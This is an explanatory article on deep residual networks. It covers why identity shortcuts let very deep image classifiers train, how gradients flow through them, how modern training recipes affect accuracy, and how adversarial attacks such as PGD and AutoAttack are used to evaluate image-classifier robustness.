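# Deep residual networks and identity mappings: why they train and how they respond to adversarial perturbations

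## Image classifiers, depth and adversarial perturbations

A deep residual network, or ResNet, is a neural network for classifying images in which each block of layers adds its input to its output. Kaiming He and colleagues introduced the design in 2015. It let them train networks of more than a hundred layers when the deepest competitive ones had about twenty. In 2016 they refined it so that a block's input passes unchanged to the next block, as an identity mapping. Like other image classifiers, residual networks are vulnerable to adversarial perturbations, which are changes to an image that are too small for a person to notice but can make the network give the wrong answer. How easily a network trains and how vulnerable it is to these perturbations both depend on what happens to a small change as it passes through a long chain of layers.

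### Layers, loss and gradients

A convolutional network takes an image as an array of numbers, three per pixel for red, green and blue. A convolutional layer slides small grids of weights, called filters, over that array. At each position it multiplies the numbers under the filter by the filter's weights and adds up the products. Each filter thus produces a new map of the image, called a channel, with high values where the filter's pattern occurs. A nonlinear function follows, usually the rectified linear unit, ReLU(x) = max(x, 0), which replaces negative numbers with zero. Without a nonlinearity, any stack of these layers would be equivalent to a single linear function. Pooling layers shrink the maps at intervals, and the last layer gives one score, or logit, per class. The softmax function turns the logits z into probabilities, p(i) = exp(zᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ), and the network predicts the most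 probable class.

Training adjusts the weights to lower a loss, a number that measures how wrong the answers are. For classifiers this is normally the cross-entropy, −log p(y), where p(y) is the probability the network assigns to the correct class y. At each step, gradient descent uses a new mini-batch of examples (often a few hundred) to find the derivative of the loss with respect to every weight, then moves each weight a small step in the direction that lowers the loss. Backpropagation computes these derivatives by applying the chain rule backwards from the loss, one layer at a time.

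Let hₖ be the output of layer k, with h₀ the image itself, and let Jₖ be the Jacobian of layer k, the matrix of derivatives that says how a small change in the layer's input changes its output. For a network of N layers,

∂L/∂hₖ = ∂L/∂h_N · J_N · … · Jₖ₊₁

The training signal for an early layer is thus a product with one matrix for every later layer. If each matrix shrinks the signal by a tenth, only about half a percent of it is left after fifty layers. The gradient has vanished, and the early layers barely learn. If each matrix instead stretches the signal by a tenth, it grows about 117-fold over the same fifty layers. The gradient has exploded, and the training steps can become so large that training diverges. Extending the product to the input h₀ gives the derivative of the loss with respect to the image, which most adversarial attacks use.

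The older sigmoid function flattens out for inputs far from zero, so its derivative there is close to zero and the gradient can vanish. ReLU has a derivative of one wherever its input is positive, which removes this cause of vanishing gradients, though the weight matrices can still shrink or stretch the gradient.

Ioffe and Szegedy (2015), in *Batch Normalization*, proposed a way to keep the scale of the values in check. For each channel, they compute the mean μ and variance σ² over the mini-batch and over all positions in the image, and replace each value x with

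γ(x − μ)/√(σ² + c) + β

where c is a tiny constant for numerical stability. The network learns γ and β along with its weights, so it can undo the normalization where that lowers the loss. After training, fixed estimates of the mean and variance take the place of the batch statistics. The output for one image then no longer depends on the other images in the batch, and the whole operation reduces to multiplying by one constant and adding another. On a leading ImageNet classifier of the time, Ioffe and Szegedy matched the original accuracy with 14 times fewer training steps. They credited a reduction in "internal covariate shift", their term for the way a layer's inputs drift as the layers before it change. The method works whether or not that explanation is right.

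### VGG and the test sets

In a plain network, each layer receives only the output of the layer before it. The standard example is VGG, named after Oxford's Visual Geometry Group, which Simonyan and Zisserman (2014) described in *Very Deep Convolutional Networks for Large-Scale Image Recognition*. To isolate the effect of depth, they kept the general layout fixed and varied the number of layers with weights from 11 to 19. Almost all the filters are 3×3. Three layers of these filters in a row cover the same 7×7 patch of input as one layer of 7×7 filters, but with C channels throughout they need 27C² weights instead of 49C², and they apply ReLU three times instead of once. The network ends with three fully connected layers, in which every output depends on every input. VGG-16 and VGG-19, the versions with 16 and 19 layers, are the plain networks that researchers most often compare with ResNets.

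The main benchmark is the 2012 competition version of ImageNet, which has 1,000 classes, with 1.3 million images for training, 50,000 for validation and 100,000 for testing. Top-1 error is the share of images for which a network's best guess is wrong, and top-5 error is the share for which the correct class is not among its five best guesses. CIFAR-10 has only 60,000 colour images of 32×32 pixels, in ten classes, so it is practical to train and compare many variants of a network on it.

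On ImageNet, with images at one fixed scale, VGG's top-1 validation error fell from 29.6% with 11 layers to 27.0% with 16, but was 27.3% with 19. Simonyan and Zisserman concluded that the error levels off at 19 layers, though they thought deeper models might still help on larger datasets. The deeper networks were also harder to start training, because badly chosen initial weights could make the gradients unstable and stall learning. To avoid this, they first trained the 11-layer network and copied some of its layers into the deeper ones. After submitting the paper, they found that a better random initialization made this unnecessary.

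The original ResNets use batch normalization throughout, but the original VGG has none because the technique came a year later. The two networks therefore differ in more than residual connections, and any difference in how easily adversarial perturbations fool them could have another cause.

### Adversarial perturbations

Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013), in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, reported that a hardly perceptible change to a correctly classified image could make a network misclassify it, and they named the altered images adversarial examples. They searched for the smallest change that would produce a chosen wrong label. Much later work fixes the size of the change first and looks for the most damaging one within it. For a network f and an image x with correct label y, the attacker looks for the perturbation d that solves

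maximize L(f(x + d), y) subject to ‖d‖ ≤ ε

while keeping x + d a valid image. The attack succeeds if the top class at x + d is no longer y. Croce and Hein (2020), in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, state the problem in this form and use the two common measures of size. The max norm, ‖d‖∞, is the largest change to any single number in the image. The Euclidean norm, ‖d‖₂, is the square root of the sum of all the squared changes.

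A CIFAR-10 image has 32 × 32 × 3 = 3,072 values, each a whole number from 0 to 255 before rescaling to the range 0 to 1. The usual max-norm limit is 8/255, so a value of 120 can become anything from 112 to 128, and all 3,072 values can change at once. If they all change by the full 8 levels, the Euclidean norm of the perturbation is about 1.74. Croce and Hein use a Euclidean limit of 0.5 on CIFAR-10, which allows a shift of about 2.3 levels in every value or 127 levels in a single value. Robust accuracy, meaning accuracy under a stated attack, therefore cannot be interpreted without the norm and the limit.

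Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, used a single linear unit that computes w·x to explain why such small changes matter. A perturbation d changes the unit's output by w·d. If each entry of d may be at most ε in size, the output rises most when every entry has size ε and the same sign as the matching weight. The rise is then εmn, where n is the number of inputs and m the average size of a weight, so it grows with the size of the image even though the limit on each pixel stays the same. Random noise of the same size has much less effect because its contributions mostly cancel. Goodfellow and colleagues argued that networks of ReLUs behave linearly enough for the same method to work on them.

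The fast gradient sign method is a one-step attack that changes every pixel value by the full limit, ε, in the direction that raises the loss: d = ε·sign(∇ₓL). *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* (2016) stresses that this attack was designed to be fast, not to find the smallest perturbation that works. Projected gradient descent (PGD) takes many smaller steps, recomputes the gradient at each one, and brings the result back within the limit whenever it goes over. Croce and Hein's AutoAttack combines four attacks: two self-adjusting versions of PGD, a search for the smallest successful perturbation, and a random search that needs no gradients. It counts an image as robust only if all four fail.

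These attacks also differ in what the attacker must know. A white-box attack uses the weights and gradients of the target network. In a transfer attack, the attacker computes the perturbation on another network, the surrogate, and tries it on the target. Szegedy and colleagues were surprised to find that some perturbations also fooled networks that had a different number of layers or were trained on different images.

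How much the attacker's knowledge matters is clear from a CIFAR-10 experiment by Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*. They used adversarial training, which replaces the ordinary loss with the loss under attack and chooses the weights θ to

minimize over θ the average of max L(f_θ(x + d), y), with the maximum over ‖d‖ ≤ ε

Adversarial training with projected gradient descent (PGD) means running PGD against the current network at every training step and training on the resulting images. The network trained this way was a widened ResNet, and the attack could change each color value of a pixel by at most 8 levels out of 255 (a max-norm limit).

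| Attack | Network that supplied the gradients | Accuracy of the target |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 87.3% |
| One step | The target | 56.1% |
| PGD, 20 steps | The target | 45.8% |
| PGD, 7 steps | An independently trained copy | 64.2% |
| PGD, 7 steps | A copy trained only on unaltered images | 86.0% |

The target network classifies fewer than half the images correctly under 20 steps of PGD with its own gradients, although the last row alone would suggest that it is almost immune.

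A universal perturbation is one fixed pattern that changes a network's label on most images. An attacker can compute it once from a sample and then add it to new images. *Universal adversarial perturbations* (Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and colleagues, 2016) limits the pattern to 10 in the max norm or 2,000 in the Euclidean norm. ImageNet validation images average about 250 and 50,000 in these norms, so either limit is roughly 4% of the average image's norm. The paper reports the fooling rate, which is the share of images whose label changes, whether or not the first label was correct. This rate is not simply the complement of robust accuracy, since a change from one wrong label to another counts towards it.

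### Gradient masking

An attack can fail because no successful perturbation exists within the limit or because the attack missed it. Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018), in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, showed that the second explanation is often correct. They examined nine defences from a 2018 conference whose designers claimed white-box robustness. Seven relied on gradient masking, in which the network has no useful gradient for the attack to follow, although damaging perturbations exist. New attacks broke six of the seven completely and the other partly. The causes they list include operations without a proper derivative, randomness in the network, and vanishing or exploding gradients in very deep computations.

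Large logits alone can cause gradient masking. If a network's logits are far apart, the probability of the correct class rounds to one, the gradient of the cross-entropy rounds to zero, and PGD has no gradient to follow. Dividing all the logits by the same constant does not change the network's decisions, but when Croce and Hein did this to one CIFAR-10 model, PGD succeeded where it had failed before. In their survey of published defences, another CIFAR-10 model kept 89.48% accuracy under self-adjusting PGD with the cross-entropy loss and 0.00% under the same method with a targeted loss that does not depend on the scale of the logits. AutoAttack gave a lower robust accuracy than the original paper for 48 of the 49 non-random models they tested, by more than ten percentage points in 13 cases.

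Athalye and colleagues list five warning signs of gradient masking: one-step attacks beat iterated ones, attacks without access to the gradients beat white-box attacks, unlimited perturbations do not always fool the network, random search finds adversarial examples that gradient-based attacks missed, and a looser limit on the perturbation does not help the attacker. These checks are useful, but *Gradient Obfuscation Checklist Test Gives a False Sense of Security* (Popovic, Paudel and colleagues, 2022) cautions that a network can show none of these signs and still have masked gradients.

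Gradient attacks can give a misleading comparison of residual and plain networks, because the two can differ in how well gradients pass through them. A deep plain network with poor gradients might withstand PGD better than a ResNet even if it has just as many damaging perturbations around each image. A researcher relying on gradient attacks alone would then mistake a difference in trainability for a difference in robustness. We should therefore ask separately why residual networks train at depths where plain networks fail and whether the same design makes them more or less vulnerable to adversarial perturbations.

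## The residual block and the degradation problem

Adding layers to a plain network helps up to a point and then makes it worse, even on the training images. He, Zhang and colleagues (2015), in *Deep Residual Learning for Image Recognition*, called this the degradation problem. On CIFAR-10, their 56-layer plain network had higher training and test error than their 20-layer one. On ImageNet, a 34-layer plain network also did worse than an 18-layer one.

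Overfitting cannot be the cause of the degradation problem, because the training error itself goes up as layers are added. A network that overfits has low training error and high test error, because it learns details of its training images that do not carry over to new ones.

This is puzzling because a deeper network can always compute the same function as a shallower one. If we copy the layers of the trained 18-layer network into the 34-layer network and set the 16 extra layers to pass on their input unchanged, the two networks give identical outputs and have the same training error. The best possible 34-layer network must therefore do at least as well on the training images as the best 18-layer network.

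A convolutional layer can pass on its input unchanged with very simple weights. The filter for each channel needs a one at its centre for that channel and zeros everywhere else. The layer's input comes out of a ReLU, so it contains no negative numbers and the next ReLU does not change it. Batch normalization's learned scale and shift can reverse the normalization, apart from small fluctuations between mini-batches. The deeper network can therefore represent a good solution, but gradient descent reaches a worse one, so the problem is one of optimization. He et al. concluded that the training methods of the time could not find such a good solution, or could not find it in a feasible time.

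### How the block works

Let H(x) be the function that a small group of layers ought to compute from its input x. In a plain network, the layers have to learn H directly. In a residual network, they learn the difference F(x) = H(x) − x, and the block adds the input back:

y = F(x) + x

If the best mapping H is the identity, the layers only need to bring the residual F to zero, which they can do by shrinking their weights. A plain block would have to build the identity out of two convolutions and a ReLU.

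The basic block in the first stage of the ImageNet network takes 64 channels of 56×56 values and processes them as follows:

1. A 3×3 convolution computes 64 new channels, and batch normalization rescales them.
2. ReLU acts on the rescaled values.
3. A second 3×3 convolution and batch normalization produce F(x). No ReLU follows yet, so F(x) can lower a value as well as raise it.
4. The block adds x to F(x), channel by channel and position by position.
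5. ReLU acts on the sum, and the result is the input of the next block.

The skip connection carries x straight to step 4. It has no weights, and its only computation is the addition. The residual branch needs at least two layers to be of much use. With only one, the block computes Wx + x before the final ReLU, which is the same as a single layer with slightly different weights, and He and colleagues saw no advantage in it.

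The final ReLU has no effect on x when F(x) is zero, because x has no negative values. When F(x) makes the sum x + F(x) negative, however, the ReLU sets it to zero, so the path from block to block is not an exact identity. The pre-activation design of 2016 removes this ReLU from the path.

A small example shows why the addition can help. Suppose that a block receives x = (2, 1) and that the best output is (2.1, 1). The first number should rise by a tenth of the second, and the second should stay as it is. Leave out batch normalization and let the two layers compute W₂·ReLU(W₁x), with 2×2 matrices W₁ and W₂. If W₁ is the identity matrix in both designs, the second matrix has to be:

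| Block | First row of W₂ | Second row of W₂ | Output of the two layers | Output of the block |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | 1, 0.1 | 0, 1 | (2.1, 1) | (2.1, 1) |
| Residual | 0, 0.1 | 0, 0 | (0.1, 0) | (2.1, 1) |

If every weight is 10% too small, the output of two layers in a row shrinks to 0.9 × 0.9 = 81% of what it should be. The plain block gives (1.70, 0.81) and misses the target by 0.44 in the Euclidean norm. The residual block gives (2.08, 1) and misses it by 0.02, because the error affects only the correction. With all the weights at zero, the plain block loses its input, while the residual block still returns (2, 1) and is off by 0.1. In a real network, batch normalization would repair a uniform shrinkage like this, but not errors that mix up the channels.

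He and colleagues hypothesized that the best function for a block is often closer to the identity than to zero, though they did not expect it to match the identity exactly. A small correction would then be easier to learn than the whole function. In the slides for their 2016 conference talk, they describe the network's task in this case as finding "small fluctuations" around the identity.

### Changes of size and the bottleneck

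The addition works only if x and F(x) have the same shape. They do in most blocks of the 34-layer residual network, ResNet-34. The network starts with a 7×7 convolution and a pooling layer, continues with 16 two-layer blocks, and ends with an average over all positions and one fully connected layer. In total, 34 of these layers have weights. The blocks form four stages with 64, 128, 256 and 512 channels. At the start of each stage after the first, the feature maps halve in height and width and the number of channels doubles, so x and F(x) have different shapes.

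He and colleagues tried two ways to make it fit. Both take only every second position of x in each direction. One then fills the missing channels with zeros, which needs no weights. The other is a projection, a 1×1 convolution that computes the required number of channels from the existing ones:

y = F(x) + Wₛx

The original ImageNet ResNets with 50 or more layers use a three-layer residual branch called a bottleneck. A 1×1 convolution reduces 256 channels to 64, a 3×3 convolution works on these 64, and another 1×1 convolution restores the 256. The three layers have 16,384 + 36,864 + 16,384 = 69,632 weights. The basic block has 73,728 weights, although its input and output have only 64 channels. Replacing the bottleneck's identity shortcut with a projection from 256 channels to 256 would add 65,536 weights and nearly double the size of the block.

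Replacing the 16 basic blocks of ResNet-34 with bottlenecks gives ResNet-50, and adding more bottlenecks gives ResNet-101 and ResNet-152. He and colleagues chose the bottleneck to save training time. They also saw degradation in plain networks with bottleneck layers, so the bottleneck does not prevent it.

### Plain and residual networks of equal size

To test the effect of the skip connections, He and colleagues trained plain and residual networks with 18 and 34 layers on ImageNet. They used zero-padding wherever the dimensions changed, so each residual network had exactly as many weights as its plain counterpart. The layers, widths and training procedure were also the same. All four networks had batch normalization after every convolution, so it does not confound the comparison as it would in a comparison with the original VGG.

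The results are top-1 errors on the validation images. Each prediction averages the network's scores over ten crops of the image, a standard procedure at the time that gives slightly lower errors than a single crop.

| Layers | Plain | Residual |
|---|---|---|
| 18 | 27.94% | 27.88% |
| 34 | 28.54% | 25.03% |

Going from 18 to 34 layers lowered the plain network's accuracy by 0.6 points and raised the residual network's by 2.85. The 34-layer plain network also had a higher training error than the 18-layer one throughout training, while the 34-layer residual network had a considerably lower training error than its 18-layer counterpart. At 18 layers, the plain and residual networks had nearly equal final errors, although the residual network learned faster at first. Skip connections therefore did little to improve the accuracy of a network that gradient descent could already train well.

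A gap of 0.6 points could in principle come from the random initial weights, since the paper gives one score for each of these networks. Much larger differences between plain and residual networks on CIFAR-10 make chance an unlikely explanation. There, the networks have 6n + 2 layers and only 16, 32 and 64 channels in their three stages, and the plain and residual versions again have equal numbers of weights. The training error of the plain networks rose as the depth went from 20 to 56 layers. With 110 layers, the plain network's error stayed above 60%. The residual networks improved all the way to 110 layers:

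| Layers in the residual network | Weights | CIFAR-10 test error |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 0.27 million | 8.75% |
| 32 | 0.46 million | 7.51% |
| 44 | 0.66 million | 7.17% |
| 56 | 0.85 million | 6.97% |
| 110 | 1.7 million | 6.43% |
| 1,202 | 19.4 million | 7.93% |

The figure for 110 layers is the best of five runs, which averaged 6.61% with a standard deviation of 0.16. The gain over 56 layers is therefore smaller than it appears in the table. At the usual learning rate, the 110-layer network took several epochs (passes through the training set) to begin learning, so He and colleagues first trained it at a tenth of that rate for about 400 steps. Without this warm-up, it still eventually reached a similar accuracy.

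The 1,202-layer network reached a training error below 0.1%, about as low as the 110-layer network's, but its test error was 1.5 percentage points higher. He and colleagues attributed this gap to overfitting, because 19.4 million weights may be far too many for 50,000 small training images. They used no dropout or other strong regularization and left open whether it would help. Deep plain networks have the opposite problem, since their training error is already too high.

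Projections made only a small difference on ImageNet. With ResNet-34, He and colleagues compared three options:

| Option | Skip connections | Top-1 error |
|---|---|---|
| A | Identity throughout, zero-padding where the dimensions change | 25.03% |
| B | Projection where the dimensions change, identity elsewhere | 24.52% |
| C | Projection in every block | 24.19% |

All three beat the plain network by at least 3.5 points. He and colleagues suggested that B does better than A because the padded channels in A have no input to add to. They attributed the further gain from C to its extra weights. They used option B for the deeper networks. This comparison shows that identity shortcuts are enough to overcome degradation at 34 layers, but not that they are better than other kinds. Highway networks, from the same year, use learned gates on the skip connections.

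With option B, the error fell further to 22.85% for ResNet-50, 21.75% for ResNet-101 and 21.43% for ResNet-152. Even the 152-layer network needs only 11.3 billion multiply-add operations per image, compared with 15.3 billion for VGG-16. An ensemble of six residual networks won the 2015 ImageNet classification competition with a top-5 test error of 3.57%.

### Small corrections and healthy gradients

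If the blocks learn small corrections, their residual branches should produce small outputs. He et al. checked this on the CIFAR-10 networks by measuring the standard deviation of every 3×3 layer's output, after batch normalization but before the ReLU or the addition. The outputs were generally smaller in the residual networks than in the plain ones. They were also smaller in the 110-layer residual network than in those with 56 or 20 layers, so each layer changed the signal less in the deeper network.

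These measurements fit the hypothesis but do not prove it. Batch normalization sets the spread of each channel to the learned factor γ, so they mainly show that training produced smaller factors in the residual networks. They come from networks that had already trained successfully, and small corrections could be a result of that success as well as a reason for it. They also do not compare the sizes of F(x) and x, which would be the most direct test of how close a block is to the identity.

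He and colleagues thought vanishing gradients were unlikely to be why their plain networks did badly, although preventing them is the more familiar explanation for why skip connections help. The derivative of x + F(x) contains an identity term, so part of the training signal passes back without being multiplied by the residual branch's weights. In the plain networks, however, batch normalization already kept the variance of the forward signal above zero, and He and colleagues found that the backward gradients had healthy norms. The 34-layer plain network also classified more than 70% of the validation images correctly, so its layers were learning something.

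"Deep Residual Learning for Image Recognition" conjectures that deep plain networks may converge exponentially slowly. Tripling the number of training steps did not remove the degradation, so if slow convergence is the cause, longer training is not a practical solution. The paper leaves the cause of the degradation for future work.

This caution applies to plain networks with batch normalization. Without normalization, gradients can still vanish or explode, as the chain rule predicts. A healthy gradient norm is also limited evidence, since it measures the gradient's length but not how far the loss will keep falling in that direction. Later explanations concern how gradients travel along paths of different lengths and how similar gradients are for similar inputs.

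### ResNets with modern training

The error rates above date from 2015, and the same architecture can do much better. In *ResNet strikes back*, Wightman, Touvron and Jégou (2021) changed only how they trained ResNet-50. (Their version halves the maps in a 3×3 convolution instead of a 1×1, a small adjustment that had become standard.) They developed three recipes, A1, A2 and A3, which differ mainly in length. With the longest, the network classified 80.4% of the ImageNet validation images correctly, compared with 75.3% for the original recipe, both using a single crop per image.

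The original recipe trains for 90 epochs with random crops and mirror images. A1 trains for 600 epochs and alters the images much more, by applying random distortions, blending pairs of images, and pasting patches of one image into another. It treats each class as a separate yes-or-no question, so a blended image can count as both a dog and a car. It also switches off a few residual branches at random during training, which is possible because the skip connections keep the rest of the network connected. The run took 110 hours on four graphics processors.

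Deeper and shallower ResNets also improved under A1, although Wightman and colleagues had tuned it only for ResNet-50:

| Network | Earlier standard training | A1 |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | 69.8% | 71.5% |
| ResNet-34 | 73.3% | 76.4% |
| ResNet-50 | 76.1% | 80.4% |
| ResNet-101 | 77.4% | 81.5% |
| ResNet-152 | 78.3% | 82.0% |

Accuracy still rises with depth at every step, so the benefit of depth that He and colleagues found does not depend on their training recipe. But Wightman and colleagues did not retrain the plain counterparts, so their results cannot show whether modern training would also shrink the degradation problem. Hugging Face's *Trick or ResNet Treat* reports even higher accuracy for the small networks with a later recipe. ResNet-18 reaches 73–74% and ResNet-34 reaches 77–78%, including pre-activation versions.

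Distillation, which trains a small network to reproduce the class probabilities of a stronger teacher network, can raise ResNet-50's accuracy further. *Knowledge distillation* (Beyer, Zhai and colleagues, 2021) reached 82.8%. *VanillaKD* (Hao, Guo and colleagues, 2023) raised this to 83.1% by training an unmodified ResNet-50 for 4,800 epochs with a vision transformer as the teacher. Part of the gain can come from data used to train only the teacher. In a shorter run of 1,200 epochs, ResNet-50 reached 82.35% with a teacher that had trained on the larger ImageNet-21K collection, and 81.97% with a teacher that had not.

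Despite these gains, newer architectures have overtaken ResNets in accuracy. *VanillaKD* also reports 85.0% for ConvNeXtV2-T, a newer convolutional network of similar size. Vision transformers, which split an image into patches and learn how strongly each patch should influence the others, overtake ResNets when there is enough training data. *Foundations and Models in Modern Computer Vision* (2025) reviews the original comparison, in which a large ResNet did better after pre-training on smaller datasets and the transformer did better after pre-training on larger ones. Both ConvNeXt and vision transformers still use skip connections.

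ResNets remain common where data or computing power is limited. On images of gastrointestinal diseases, *Accuracy Is Not Enough* (2026) found that ResNet-50 matched the accuracy of a standard vision transformer while using 3.6 times fewer weights and 4.3 times fewer operations. *Evaluation and Analysis of Deep Neural Transformers and Convolutional Neural Networks* (2025) compared two versions of an object detector for aerial and satellite images, one built on a ResNet variant and the other on a transformer of nearly equal size. The ResNet version scored 11 points higher on one dataset, but the gap narrowed on a larger one. Ecologists often use ResNets for wildlife photographs, according to *Camera trap classification with deep learning under ground truth uncertainty* (2026).

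Researchers still commonly use ResNet-50 to study neural networks. *Specification-Aware Predictive Uncertainty Decomposition* (2026), for instance, trains twenty ResNet-50s from scratch on ImageNet to study uncertainty in their predictions. In 2025, Victoria Bela reported in the *South China Morning Post* that a *Nature* analysis had found the ResNet paper to be the most cited scientific paper of the century so far.

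The accuracy of a ResNet-50 depends on which trained weights it uses. PyTorch, a widely used software library, offers two sets, an old one with 76.1% accuracy and a new one with 80.9%. *MAPS* (2026), a study of how vision models respond to controlled 3D scenes, lists ResNet-50 with the old weights at 76.1% and ConvNeXt-Tiny at 82.5%. With the new weights, the gap would shrink from 6.4 points to 1.6.

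Training two architectures with the same recipe does not fully solve this problem. Wightman and colleagues compared ResNet-50 with DeiT-S, a vision transformer of about the same size, after tuning one 300-epoch recipe for each:

| Recipe | ResNet-50 | DeiT-S |
|---|---|---|
| Tuned for ResNet-50 | 79.9% | 79.6% |
| Tuned for DeiT-S | 79.2% | 80.4% |

Each network is more accurate than the other when both are trained with the recipe tuned for it. Some of this difference could be chance, since training ResNet-50 with 100 different random seeds gave a standard deviation of 0.1 points. The transformer's 1.2-point lead under its own recipe is well beyond that, but ResNet-50's 0.3-point lead under its own is less certain. On a separate set of 10,000 newer test images, the transformer was slightly ahead even with ResNet-50's recipe, at 68.1% against 67.9%. Differences in adversarial robustness between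 downloaded ResNets and VGG networks may likewise reflect how the networks were trained, not only their architecture.

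## Identity shortcuts and pre-activation

The residual block of 2015 does not quite pass its input on unchanged, because it applies a ReLU after the addition. In *Identity Mappings in Deep Residual Networks*, He, Zhang and colleagues (2016) worked out how signals and gradients would travel if the path from block to block were an exact identity. They altered the skip connections of a 110-layer network in several ways to see how much the identity matters, then reordered the layers in the block so that only the addition remains on the path.

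### A sum in place of a product

In general form, block k takes an input xₖ and computes

yₖ = h(xₖ) + Fₖ(xₖ)

xₖ₊₁ = f(yₖ)

Here h is what the skip connection does to the input, Fₖ is the residual branch, and f is whatever follows the addition. In the original ResNet, h is the identity in most blocks and f is ReLU. If f is the identity as well, the two lines reduce to

xₖ₊₁ = xₖ + Fₖ(xₖ)

The next block adds the output of its own branch:

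xₖ₊₂ = xₖ₊₁ + Fₖ₊₁(xₖ₊₁) = xₖ + Fₖ(xₖ) + Fₖ₊₁(xₖ₊₁)

Every further block contributes one more term, so for any later block m,

xₘ = xₖ + Σ Fᵢ(xᵢ), with i running from k to m − 1

The input of a late block is the input of any earlier block plus the outputs of all the branches in between. In a plain network, if we ignore normalization and ReLU, the signal is instead the input multiplied by one weight matrix after another.

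The gradient follows from the chain rule. With L as the loss and I as the identity matrix,

∂L/∂xₖ = ∂L/∂xₘ · ∂xₘ/∂xₖ = ∂L/∂xₘ · (I + ∂/∂xₖ Σ Fᵢ(xᵢ))

Multiplying out the bracket gives two terms:

∂L/∂xₖ = ∂L/∂xₘ + ∂L/∂xₘ · ∂/∂xₖ Σ Fᵢ(xᵢ)

The first term is the full gradient at block m. It reaches block k without passing through any weights, no matter how many blocks lie between them. The second term contains all the gradient contributions that pass through at least one branch.

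In a residual network with three blocks that each handle a single number, and whose branches multiply their input by 0.1, an input of 1 becomes 1.1, then 1.21, then 1.331. The derivative of the output with respect to the input is also 1.331. The direct path contributes 1, and the paths through the branches contribute 0.331. Three plain layers that each multiply their input by 0.1 would have a derivative of 0.001. If the weights shrink to zero, the derivative falls to 1 in the residual network and to 0 in the plain one.

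The gradient at block k can therefore vanish only if the second term cancels the first. He and colleagues thought this unlikely, because the derivative of the summed branches would have to equal −1 for every example in a mini-batch. This is a plausibility argument, not a proof, and it does not rule out exploding gradients. If every branch adds a tenth of the incoming gradient in the same direction, the gradient grows about 172-fold over 54 blocks, even with exact identity shortcuts. The formula also describes only the gradient that arrives at a block, which must still pass back through the second layer's weights to reach the first layer of a two-layer branch.

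For the original ResNet, both formulas are approximations. The ReLU after the addition sets negative sums to zero and blocks their gradient. The skip connection is also not an identity in the blocks that halve the size of the feature maps. There are only two such blocks in the CIFAR network and three in the ImageNet network, so He and colleagues did not expect them to have an exponential effect.

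### What happens when the shortcut scales its input

Suppose that the skip connection of block i multiplies its input by a number λᵢ. Two blocks in a row then give

xₖ₊₂ = λₖ₊₁λₖxₖ + λₖ₊₁Fₖ(xₖ) + Fₖ₊₁(xₖ₊₁)

After many blocks, the product of all the scales multiplies the direct term, in the forward signal and in the gradient alike:

∂L/∂xₖ = ∂L/∂xₘ · (λₖλₖ₊₁…λₘ₋₁ · I + terms that pass through the branches)

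The 110-layer ResNet has 54 blocks. If every shortcut scale λ is 0.9, the gradient's direct term shrinks to about 0.003 of its original size across the network. If every λ is 0.99, it shrinks to 0.58, and if every λ is 1.1, it grows by a factor of about 172. With scales below one, most of the gradient for the early blocks must pass through the weight layers, as in a plain network. For a more complicated skip connection, such as a convolution, the product of its derivatives replaces the product of the scales.

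To test the argument, He and colleagues changed the skip connections in all 54 blocks and trained each version on CIFAR-10. Some of their versions use a learned gate from highway networks, a design that Srivastava, Greff and Schmidhuber (2015), in *Training Very Deep Networks*, had tested a few months before the first ResNets. A highway layer computes

y = T(x)·H(x) + (1 − T(x))·x, where T(x) = σ(Wx + b)

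H is an ordinary layer, and σ(z) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ) is the sigmoid, which returns values between 0 and 1. The layer copies its input where T(x) is close to 0 and behaves like an ordinary layer where T(x) is close to 1. The bias b determines how open the gate is at the start of training, so a strongly negative bias makes every layer nearly copy its input at first.

In the ResNet version, the exclusive gate multiplies the residual branch by g(x) and the skip connection by 1 − g(x). The shortcut-only gate multiplies the skip connection by 1 − g(x) and leaves the residual branch unchanged. The errors are medians of five runs, and the paper reports any error above 20% simply as a failure.

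| Skip connection | Residual branch | CIFAR-10 test error |
|---|---|---|
| Identity | Unscaled | 6.61% |
| None (plain network) | Unscaled | Above 20% |
| Times 0.5 | Unscaled | Above 20% |
| Times 0.5 | Times 0.5 | 12.35% |
| Exclusive gate, initial bias −6 | Same gate | 8.70% |
| Shortcut-only gate, initial bias 0 | Unscaled | 12.86% |
| Shortcut-only gate, initial bias −6 | Unscaled | 6.91% |
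| 1×1 convolution | Unscaled | 12.22% |
| Dropout of half the values | Unscaled | Above 20% |

No alternative does better than the identity, and the only one that comes close starts out almost as an identity. He and colleagues used the same product to explain why dropout failed, since randomly removing half the values scales the signal by 0.5 on average. They also tried these skip connections on ImageNet with ResNet-101. By the first learning rate cut, the training error was clearly higher than with identity shortcuts, and they stopped the runs there to save computing time.

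The product of the scales cannot fully explain the results, however. Both versions with a half-scaled shortcut have the same product, about 6 × 10⁻¹⁷ over 54 blocks, but one fails and the other reaches 12.35% error. The direct term is so small that the successful version must get almost all of its long-range signal through the branches. Its shortcuts may still help over short distances, since three in a row keep an eighth of the signal.

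The exclusive gates are also hard to explain by the product alone. If we ignore the gate's weights and look only at its bias, we can calculate how much of the signal the skip connections carry at the start of training:

| Initial bias | Carried by one skip connection | Carried by 54 in a row | Test error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.5 | 6 × 10⁻¹⁷ | Above 20% |
| −5 | 0.9933 | 0.70 | Above 20% |
| −6 | 0.9975 | 0.87 | 8.70% |
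| −7 | 0.9991 | 0.95 | 9.81% |

Training fails with a gate bias of −5, even though most of the direct signal is preserved at first. The gates may open further as the network learns, or something else in the set-up may be at fault. The rise in error from −6 to −7 has a more obvious cause. He and colleagues point out that the closer the skip connection is to an identity, the more the same gate suppresses the residual branch. At −7 the gate initially lets through less than a thousandth of the branch's output.

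### Why more flexible shortcuts train worse

A 1×1 convolution can represent the identity exactly, and a shortcut-only gate can approximate it arbitrarily closely. Networks with these shortcuts can therefore compute practically anything that networks with identity shortcuts can, and they have more weights. But their training error is higher, so the problem is optimization, as it was for deep plain networks.

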